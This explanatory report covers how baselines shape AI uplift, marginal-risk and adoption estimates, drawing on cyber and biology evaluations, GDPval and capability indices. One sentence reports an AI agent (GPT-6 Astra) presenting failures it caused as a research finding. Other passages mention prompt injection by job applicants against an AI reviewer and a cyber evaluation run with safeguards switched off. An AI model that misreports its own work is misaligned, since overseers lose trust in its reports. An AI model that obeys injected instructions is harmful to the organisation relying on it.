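# Judging AI against current tools or against a fixed baseline, for forecasting and for risk

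## What a baseline is and why the choice matters

Any statement about how capable an AI system is compares it with something else, which researchers call the baseline. The baseline might be the tools people use now, the previous model, a rival's model, a trained professional, or the world in some earlier year. Two people can agree on every test score and still disagree about how impressive a system is because they have different baselines in mind. The choice matters because forecasters use these comparisons to guess how widely a system will spread, and several AI companies use them to decide when a model needs stronger protection against misuse.

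One example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes that test AI models, it attacked a simulated corporate network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It was well behind the leading US models, which averaged 28.5 steps, but well ahead of GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 and had been the strongest open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) for such work a month earlier. Results were also mixed in a test on 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. Kimi K3 scored 32% against 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never got full control of a target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

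The testers switched off some of the US models' safeguards (measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as refusals, monitoring and security) to measure the models' full ability. The public versions have these safeguards on, so an attacker with an ordinary account doesn't automatically get the 28.5-step tool. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Someone choosing a model to probe their own company's defences would consider Kimi K3 a middling product, unless it was cheap, while someone worried about what strangers can now download would see a jump from step 11 to step 17. It isn't obvious that one baseline can show both whether people will use a model and whether it is dangerous.

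### A worked example

Suppose 100 people attempt a difficult task. With the tools of 2021, 10 of them complete it. Four models then come out one after another, and the number who complete the task rises to 14 with the first, 18 with the second, 22 with the third and 26 with the fourth.

A baseline can be fixed, like the tools of 2021, or it can move as technology improves, like "the model before this one," which changes with every release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names two baselines common in work on AI risk, "pre-AI" for one without modern AI systems and "post-AI" for one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The term "pre-AI" is a little loose, since the paper's example is a world with 2023-level technology, and ChatGPT was already public by then.

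Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the baseline tools:

uplift = result with the system − result with the baseline

| Tools | People in 100 who complete the task | Compared with the predecessor | Compared with 2021 tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 tools | 10 | – | – |
| Model 1 | 14 | +4 (1.40 times) | +4 (1.40 times) |
| Model 2 | 18 | +4 (1.29 times) | +8 (1.80 times) |
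| Model 3 | 22 | +4 (1.22 times) | +12 (2.20 times) |
| Model 4 | 26 | +4 (1.18 times) | +16 (2.60 times) |

Model 4 adds 4 points over its predecessor and 16 over the 2021 tools. Both figures are correct and describe the same 26 people.

Each model adds exactly 4 people, so progress is steady when measured by differences, but it seems to slow when measured by ratios to the predecessor, which fall from 1.40 to 1.18 because the predecessor keeps getting better. The choice of outcome also matters. Model 4 multiplies successes by 2.6 relative to 2021 but cuts failures by only 18%, from 90 to 74.

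A published ratio is therefore hard to interpret without its starting point. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology problems to people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use several large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), and others had only the internet. The LLM users were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This is a large effect, but a ratio of 4.16 fits a rise from 5% to 21% as well as one from 20% to 83%, and these would mean very different things for how many people can do the work.

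On some scales, a difference in points represents a ratio. UK AISI / CAISI also place models on a common scale of cyber ability, where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task (odds being successes divided by failures). On such a scale, Model 4 would score about 38 points above Model 3 and 200 above the 2021 tools.

The invented numbers are close to some real ones. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and risks) gives scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions that include images. Mythos Preview scored 0.574, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.483, and human experts averaged 0.221. The new model's score is 1.19 times the older model's and 2.6 times the experts' average.

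A few months later, the comparison with the predecessor showed no gain. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 0.58 for that model on the same test and 0.59 for Claude Mythos 5, while the ratio to the experts was still 2.6. The 0.01 difference means little, because Anthropic had just revised the test software. Mythos 5 scores 0.56 on the old version, so changing the software moved the score more than changing the model did. Moving baselines generally have this problem, because the differences between successive models are small and measurement error can easily hide them.

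### From uplift to risk

The meaning of "uplift" is less settled than the formula suggests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how several organisations use the word and finds that their definitions contradict one another. RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK institute defines uplift in terms of bad actors and harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, and has used it to mean the change in a model's performance from one version to the next. That definition leaves out human performance and uses a baseline that moves with each new version.

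Uplift is also not yet risk. Absolute risk is the total amount of risk, whoever or whatever contributes to it. Marginal risk is the difference in risk between a situation with a given model and a stated baseline. Suppose the task in the example is a harmful one, that 1,000 people attempt it, and that every success does the same damage. With Model 4 available, 260 succeed. The marginal risk of Model 4 is 40 successes if the baseline is Model 3, and 160 if the baseline is the tools of 2021. The absolute risk is all 260, including the 100 who would have managed without any of the models. (This assumes that the number of attempts stays at 1,000. If an easier task attracts more people, the marginal risk will be larger than the uplift alone would suggest.)

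*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how every step of a scenario would go without LLMs, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates what LLMs add. Loss of control, where an AI system escapes its operators' direction, needs different treatment because there is no version of that scenario without AI to use as a baseline.

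Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that absolute risk is hard to estimate directly because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, which leaves too little evidence to pin down a probability. A comparison can be informative even when the probabilities on both sides are uncertain. But a marginal risk estimate can't be interpreted without its baseline, and according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), AI organisations have no shared baseline.

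### The kinds of baseline

Williams and colleagues list four possible baselines: human performance, the world at a past date, the developer's previous model, and a competitor's model. Anyone interested in adoption also needs a fifth, the tool now in use.

| Baseline | Fixed or moving | What the comparison can tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human performance | Fixed if the people work without AI, moving if they use current AI | Whether a system can stand in for a person's skill |
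| The world at a past date | Fixed | How far capability has moved in total since then |
| The developer's previous model | Moving | What the newest release adds |
| A competitor's model | Moving | Whether the same ability is already available elsewhere |
| The tool now in use | Moving | Whether a user has a reason to switch |

"Human performance" is vague until someone specifies which humans. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on an RNA sequence design task that 57 people from the top of the US labour market had also attempted. The model's average result beat three quarters of them but not the best, so whether it had "reached human level" depends on which of the 57 it is compared with. The humans' tools matter too. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with LLMs outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but those experts worked without LLMs and might well have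 kept their lead if they had used the same models.

To test against a baseline set at a past date, researchers have to recreate the resources people had then. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), an eight-week laboratory trial, the organisers handed out laptops and phones with firewalls that blocked every known LLM tool, including AI summaries in search engines. But firewalls can't restore the web as it was. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, mentions control groups restricted to "2023 level online resources" and warns that today's internet already differs, with AI in search engines and AI-written text on web pages. If the control group uses some of this material, the trial will probably understate the uplift.

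Even a comparison with an earlier model depends on which one is chosen. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists with PhDs wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders counted how many of 18 possible critical failures each protocol contained. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. The new model's advantage is therefore 2.3 failures over Opus 4.6 but 1.3 over Opus 4.5. The groups using these models had only 10 to 12 people each, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days while the others had three, so Opus 4.5 may not actually be better than Opus 4.6 at this task. The trial also included six people with only the internet, who did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group.

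Comparisons with competitors are often expressed in units of time. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched each open-weight model's score. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on a general index, and the best proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Proprietary models had reached 337 about 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and the other 29 days had passed since then. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a longer lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks alone, for models from earlier in the year. Both lags are measured against models the testers could access. But a frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time, released or not, and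 Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The baseline can also be the tool already in use. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MARIA* that an organisation must compare an AI system with the existing process it would take over before deploying it. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing state of the art. Unlike a new train, which usually replaces an old one, a new AI model is usually added to those already online. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, compares a model's knowledge with that of experts and its usefulness with that of the most easily accessible alternative, which was the internet in the team's trials.

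For an ordinary user, usefulness depends partly on price. AISI found that the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on narrow cyber tasks, five months after Opus 4.5 came out. That is no advance in capability, but on the tasks both models solved every time, at advertised prices, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

### Capability thresholds

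A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds at which a company may stop deploying or further developing a model until its safeguards are sufficient. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 crosses the threshold, and treats the model as if it does. The model's safeguards include classifiers that screen use in real time, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of its parameters.

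"Significantly help" implies a comparison but doesn't specify a baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many thresholds also refer to increasing human capabilities without specifying whether those humans already have AI. Company policies that do name a baseline don't all use the same one. Suppose a policy called for stronger safeguards once a model enabled 10 more people in 100 to complete the task in the worked example. Models 3 and 4 would meet that threshold if compared with the tools of 2021, since they enable 12 and 16 more people respectively. But no model in the series would meet it if compared with its own predecessor, because the largest increase is 4.

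## Advantage over the tool in use as a predictor of adoption

An AI system can beat unaided people by a wide margin and still sell poorly, because few buyers are choosing between that system and nothing. The case for using current tools as the baseline starts from this point. A user chooses among the options available now. The gain from switching is the value of the new tool minus the value of the old one, and switching itself costs money, time or disruption. If so, the user adopts the new tool when

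V_new − V_old > C

Here V_new and V_old are each tool's value to this user over the period they expect to use it, minus what they pay for it, and C is the one-off cost of switching.

The gain over a fixed baseline is a different quantity. If V_0 is the value of doing the work with no tool at all, then

V_new − V_0 = (V_new − V_old) + (V_old − V_0)

The user already has the second part of that sum. When the existing tools are good, it can be most of the total.

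The sociologist Everett Rogers (*Diffusion of Innovations*, 5th ed., 2003) called the gain over the old tool "relative advantage". TheoryHub's *Relative advantage* gives his definition as the degree to which people view an innovation as better than the idea it supersedes. According to *Understanding Diffusion of Innovations*, a summary of the theory, users measure this in whatever terms matter to them, such as money, prestige or convenience. Predicting behaviour therefore means using the values users perceive in the inequality, because the true values show what users ought to do, which can be quite different.

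### A business example

A company processes 120,000 invoices a year and pays its clerks $30 an hour. It already has invoice software, and a vendor offers it an AI system.

| Option | Invoices per hour | Staff cost per year | Licence per year | Total per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No software | 10 | $360,000 | – | $360,000 |
| Installed software | 40 | $90,000 | $20,000 | $110,000 |
| AI system | 50 | $72,000 | $25,000 | $97,000 |

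A clerk with the AI system is five times as fast as an unaided clerk, and the system saves $263,000 a year compared with having no software. Compared with the installed software, it saves $13,000 a year. If the company expects to keep the system for three years, it would save $39,000, which is less than the $60,000 cost of moving the records, retraining the clerks and running both systems side by side for a while, so it doesn't switch. A competitor that still processes invoices by hand would save $789,000 over three years and might well buy the AI system immediately, skipping the older software.

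Now the vendor releases a version that handles 60 invoices an hour. The total falls to $85,000 a year, the three-year saving rises to $75,000, and the company switches. The break-even point is a little over 55 invoices an hour. The vendor could therefore have improved the product steadily from 10 invoices an hour to 50, a fivefold gain, without winning any customers of this kind, and then won all of them with a further 20% improvement.

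How suddenly users switch to a better product depends on how much their switching costs vary. If the product offers every user the same gain, it attracts those whose switching costs are below that gain. When most companies have switching costs near $60,000, raising the gain from $39,000 to $75,000 brings nearly all of them over at once. When switching costs range evenly from nothing to $1 million, the same improvement brings over fewer than 4% of them. A forecaster who knows only how much the product has improved can't tell these cases apart.

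### Hybrid corn

The classic evidence that relative advantage drives adoption comes from American farming. Hybrid seed covered about 0.1% of the country's corn acreage in 1933 and 96.3% in 1960, but some regions took it up years before others. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the figures for each state and crop-reporting district:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P(t) is the share of corn acreage under hybrid seed in year t, K is the ceiling it approaches, b is the speed of uptake, and a sets when uptake starts. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4/b years, which is about four and a half years for a district with b = 1 and almost nine for one with b = 0.5.

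The curves fitted well, with R-squared values of 0.98 and above according to AcaWiki's *Hybrid corn*. A good fit alone doesn't show that profit was the cause, because Edwin Mansfield derived the same S-shaped curve by assuming that people become more likely to switch as more of their neighbours do, as in an epidemic. The differences between regions are better evidence. The subtitle of Griliches (1960), *Hybrid corn and the economics of innovation*, attributes geographic differences in use to "differences in the profitability of that use". Profitability here means the extra profit from hybrid seed over the seed a farmer already planted, which is relative advantage measured in money.

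AcaWiki reports that Griliches explained start dates differently, by how profitable it was for seed suppliers to enter each local market, given its density and the costs of innovation and marketing. Farmers in a district that no supplier had reached had no new seed to compare with the old, however large the gain would have been.

Dixon (1980), in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, re-examined how much profitability explains the speed of diffusion, using later data, better estimation methods and alternative measures of that speed, so the question was still open more than twenty years on. Sutch, in *The 1936 Corn Belt Drought and Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, adds the effect of the weather, which was especially bad in 1934 and 1936. If hybrids withstood drought better, the failure of the old varieties in those years raised the gain from switching even though the new seed was no better than before.

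### Counting the time spent checking

For AI, the hard part of the inequality is usually V_new, because somebody has to check the output. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured how long this checking takes and what it costs in wages. The study includes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. For 220 of them, other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. The expert needed an average of 404 minutes per task, worth $361 in wages. Reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, worth $86.

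GPT-5 produced its attempts about 90 times as fast as the expert. But a worker who tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough spends

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R is the review time, H is the expert's own time and w is the share of attempts that graders rated better than the expert's. Cost works the same way.

| Model | Share of attempts rated better (w) | Speed-up, ignoring review | Speed-up with review and redoing | Cost advantage with review and redoing |
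| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.90 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.13 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.18 times |

The model saves time only if its win rate, w, is greater than (M + R)/H, which is about 28%. GPT-4o drafted faster than any of the other models but would have slowed the experts down because its win rate was below this threshold, while o4-mini was just above it. Above the threshold, the speed-up grows at an increasing rate as w rises. At GPT-5's drafting speed, a model that won half the comparisons would give a speed-up of 1.28 times, and one that won 90% would give 2.6 times. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that review alone limits GPT-5 to a speed-up of about 3.6 times in this workflow, even if every attempt were perfect.

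The figure of 1.12 is probably too low, because it assumes that the expert starts from scratch whenever the model's attempt loses. When other experts looked at GPT-5's losing attempts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and they called only about 29% bad or catastrophic. Lijo therefore treats 1.12 and 3.56 as the two ends of a range, depending on how much work it takes to fix a losing attempt. Neither end accounts for serious mistakes that the reviewer misses. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate a figure of 1.39 for a worker who keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough.

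All of these speed-ups use an unaided expert as the baseline. An expert who already used o3 in this way would spend about 373 minutes per task, and moving to GPT-5 would cut that to 360. The gain over the tool in use is about 13 minutes on a job that takes nearly seven hours by hand.

Models have improved a great deal since then. *How close is AI to taking my job*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that GPT-5.2 soon reached parity with the experts on these tasks, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. If parity means winning about half the comparisons, the speed-up is still only around 1.3 times, so the muted effects are less puzzling than they seem.

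Organisations could avoid the ceiling by reviewing less, but 74% of survey respondents in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) still relied on people to validate their AI agents' output. Having another AI check the output is not a simple fix. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that an automated judge struggles with freelance projects such as 3D renderings because it has to open the files in the right professional software and inspect them as a client would, and today's agents are weakest at those skills.

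More recent models still fall short on complete pieces of work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get, and made one attempt without human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric on average. Any of this work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, and then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

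One task, making a basic chart, had already crossed the threshold. Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general capability index.

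This test is stricter than the inequality requires. Epoch AI asked whether a model could do the task alone, but a user gains whenever drafting, checking and fixing together take less effort than the current method. A draft that meets 65% of the rubric might save or waste hours, depending on how hard it is to find and fix the other 35%.

### Errors that get through

Time saved is only part of the value if the work also gets worse. Lijo proposes measuring both, by auditing the finished work from people with and without the tool, and then calculating a break-even cost:

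break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per task / extra errors per task

A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks is worth using if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later.

For one experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. By Lijo's calculation, the tool was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to undo, which seems unlikely for most advice that clients pay for.

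The consultant who saves those 11.5 minutes often isn't the person who later finds and fixes the mistake. A tool can therefore spread among employees even if it costs their employer more than it saves. Users also misjudge how much time they save. Lijo notes that programmers in a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, were wrong about their own speed-up by about 40 percentage points.

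Lijo tested what happens when a checker trusts a tool too much, using an AI model as the checker. The model reviewed short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true rate, it always did some checking, and no wrong figure got through. When told that only 3% of the briefs had errors, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later damage. Someone measuring only checking time would have concluded that the misinformed checker had the better tool. Human checkers may behave differently.

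Learning when checking is unnecessary is a switching cost. If an error takes ten hours to unwind and finding one takes five minutes on average, Lijo calculates that checking is not worthwhile if fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is below that threshold, an organisation would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

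### MARIA: comparing without a right answer

An audit needs someone who can tell good output from bad, which nobody can do for some kinds of work. A court can't find out what a defendant it detained would have done on bail, and fraud by an approved supplier may come to light only years later. Chen and colleagues designed MARIA for organisations in this position. They split marginal risk into measures including reliability, security, fairness, privacy and cost, and assume that the risks of the existing process are acceptable.

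Evaluators compare the two systems with each other, rather than with the truth, in up to three ways. Predictability covers how much a system's output varies when the same input is repeated or reworded. Capability covers benchmark scores, speed, cost and agreement with human reviewers. In the third comparison, "interaction dominance", the systems play simple games against each other, such as trying to change each other's stated beliefs or predict each other's next move. One system dominates only if it is no worse on any dimension the evaluators selected and better on at least one. If neither dominates, the evaluators call the two incomparable and specify what further test might decide between them.

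In the case study, two people at an organisation score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if their weighted totals are too far apart. The proposed process replaces one of the two with a large language model. Chen and colleagues had the model score every application ten times and also gave it paraphrased and reordered versions. Human and AI reviewers were both self-consistent, but they scored at systematically different levels, and the AI was slightly more sensitive to wording. A human and the AI generally agreed less than two humans did, which changed how often the process needed a third reviewer. The new process was faster but vulnerable to prompt injection, where an applicant hides instructions to the AI in the submitted text. Because it was better on speed but worse on security, neither process dominates the other, and the two are incomparable under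 MARIA's rule.

A more basic weakness of the method is that a reviewer can be consistent without being accurate. One that gave every application a 3 would score perfectly on repeatability. And because the method treats the existing process as the standard, an AI reviewer that corrected a bias shared by both humans would be marked as disagreeing with them. MARIA is probably most useful for finding the cases where the old and new processes differ, so that experts can spend their limited time on those.

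### Network effects, rules and habit

The inequality treats each user separately, but some tools are worth more when other people use them. Suppose a team of 20 shares a document editor, and each member gets $50 a month of value from every colleague on the same tool. A new editor is worth $300 a month more to each member, regardless of who else uses it. The first person to switch would gain $300 and lose $950, so nobody switches, although everyone would be better off if they all did. Once seven have switched, each of the others gains by following, even if the new editor never improves again. This probably matters less for chatbots than for shared software, since a chatbot works about as well when nobody else in the office uses it.

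Rules can decide whether a tool is adopted, regardless of how it compares with the one in use. A law or security policy may forbid a tool that would pay for itself many times over, or require one that users don't want. Some rules, such as those for European transport, also make the tool in use the legal baseline.

Habit is a less visible obstacle, because a user who never tries the new tool never compares it with the old one. The Open University's *Diffusion of innovations* explains that relative advantage is only one of five characteristics that Rogers thought influence uptake. Another is compatibility, or how well an innovation fits what people already do, which can be treated as part of the effort of switching. Someone choosing a model from a menu in an app can switch with almost no effort, so a slight preference is enough. A company that has tested its instructions and safeguards with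 one model has much more to redo.

### Uses with no earlier tool

Sometimes there is no old tool, because the work was too expensive or too difficult to attempt. V_old is then the value of leaving the work undone, so the gain over the tool in use equals the gain over a world without the technology. The newest models may matter most here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judges that Claude Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday uses, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks and for raising one's ambitions. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, note that Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many tasks, so they built their benchmark around fields such as chip design and biology, where they expect frontier models to have the most impact.

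Economic historians met the same problem with railroads. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel asked what the United States would have lost in 1890 if it had moved its freight by the next best means, which were waterways and wagons. Fogel's "social saving" is the extra cost of carrying the same goods that way:

social saving = (cost per ton without railroads − cost per ton by rail) × tons carried

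For agricultural goods, the railroads' advantage over other transport was worth about 2.7% of gross national product, far less than their reputation would suggest. Railroads still spread across the country, because a shipper needs only a cheaper route to switch. A technology can therefore win most of the traffic while adding only a few per cent to national income.

The main objection is that the calculation holds the rest of the economy fixed. Without railroads, many farms and factories would have been somewhere else or would not have existed, and canals carrying so much extra freight might have become congested and more expensive. The calculation also errs in the other direction. It overstates the loss by applying the higher price to the full tonnage, when people would have shipped less at that price. It isn't obvious which error is larger.

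Estimates of AI's value based on existing jobs have the same gap. Patwardhan and colleagues collected tasks only from work that professionals already do, so the speed-ups they report leave out work that becomes worth doing only once a model can do it.

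## Fixed yardsticks for measuring progress over years

To forecast where AI will be in 2030, a forecaster needs to know how far it has already come, and comparisons with the tool in use don't show that. In the worked example with 100 people, someone who records only each model's gain over its predecessor gets 4 every time, although the number of successes has risen from 10 to 26.

Anyone who has kept the individual gains can recover the total. The four gains add up to 16, and the four ratios to the predecessor multiply to 2.6. This works only because people attempted the same task with every model. AI tests rarely last that long, so researchers have to compare models that were given different tests. Statisticians who track prices have the same problem, because the things people buy keep changing.

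### Two ways to build an index

A fixed-base price index follows the cost of one unchanging basket of goods. A chain-linked index compares each year only with the year before, using an up-to-date basket, and multiplies the yearly changes together. In one example, coffee is half price in year 2 and shoppers stock up.

| Year | Price of a loaf | Price of a bag of coffee | Loaves bought | Bags bought | Fixed-base index | Chain-linked index |
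| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | $1.00 | $0.50 | 10 | 30 | 75 | 75 |
| 3 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 120 |

The year 1 basket costs $20, then $15, then $20 again, so the fixed-base index ends where it started. The first link of the chain uses the same basket and equals $15 / $20, or 0.75. The second link uses the year 2 basket, with its 30 bags of coffee, which costs $25 in year 2 and $40 in year 3, or 1.6 times as much. Multiplying the links gives 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.2, so the chain shows a 20% rise even though every price is back at its starting point, an effect economists call chain drift.

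A fixed basket becomes less accurate as it ages. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis used to measure economic growth using the prices of a single base year. That method overstated growth because it valued new computers at the much higher prices of several years earlier, so the bureau switched to chain-linking in 1996.

Both methods have counterparts in AI. METR's time horizon measures every task in one constant unit, the time a person needs to do it, while the Epoch Capabilities Index links overlapping tests into something like a chain.

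### METR's time horizon

The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. It measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how this number is calculated. METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. When METR lacks reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

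The model then makes six attempts at every task, about 1,000 runs in all, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. In terms of odds, the curve is

odds of success = (h / t)^s

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and s is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1, which means a 50% chance. With h at two hours and s at 1, the model succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 80% of half-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

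The curve is smoother than the behaviour it summarises. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its chance of completing a user's two-hour task therefore depends heavily on the task and is often far from 50%.

By May 2026, METR had added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon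 doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are reasonably consistent, since going from GPT-5's horizon to 40 hours takes 4.1 doublings, or about 15 months at that pace, and GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most AI benchmarks have no human timings. Epoch AI finds that they also tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and the test can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale.

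The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The parameter a measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

This links models that never took the same test. For example, suppose model A scores 20% on an old benchmark and model B scores 80%. If a, the benchmark's sharpness, is 1, B is 2.77 units above A. On a newer, harder benchmark with the same a, B scores 20% and model C scores 50%, so C is 1.39 units above B. That places C 4.16 units above A, a comparison that relies entirely on B. If the new benchmark were twice as sharp, with a at 2, the same scores would place C only 0.69 units above B. The fit can estimate a only if several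 models of different strengths have taken both benchmarks.

The size of a unit and the position of zero are conventions, as with degrees Celsius. GPT-5 scores 150 on the current scale, but the ratio of another score to 150 has no meaning. Differences between scores are more useful. Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of November 11, 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so five points is roughly four months of progress at that rate. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched Fable 5.2 within days.

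Published scores for GPT-6 Astra differ. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166. The most likely reason for the difference is that Epoch AI refits the whole scale as results come in, although a different setting of the model could also explain it. Anyone calculating a gap between models should take both scores from the same edition of the scale. The uncertainty is also large. Epoch AI lists Claude Fable 5 at 161, with a range from 158.2 to 169.2. Much of that uncertainty probably shifts the scores of neighbouring models in the same direction, in which case the gaps between them are more certain than the scores themselves.

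### People as the reference

The index shows which models are stronger, but a score of 174 means little to someone outside the field. A comparison with people is easier to understand, and people change slowly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives both reasons for using human abilities as its reference in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. It describes human abilities as "relatively fixed over time" and warns that AI progress may quickly overtake frameworks that rely on benchmarks alone.

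The OECD's framework has nine scales, for abilities such as language, social interaction and creativity, with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 means matching every aspect of the human ability. Many of the levels have no formal tests, so experts use their own judgement for those. The first ratings describe AI as of November 2024 and are badly out of date, but the levels were chosen to keep the same meaning over time, and they have. Because each scale ends at human ability, it can't be used to measure further progress once AI passes that level.

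The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. METR uses a narrower reference group, whose testers have about five years of relevant experience on average and mostly attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without background knowledge, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the project would often be much quicker. METR therefore thinks its task lengths probably overstate how long experts would take in their own jobs. Counting only successful attempts could make the estimates shorter, because the slowest people may be the ones who gave up.

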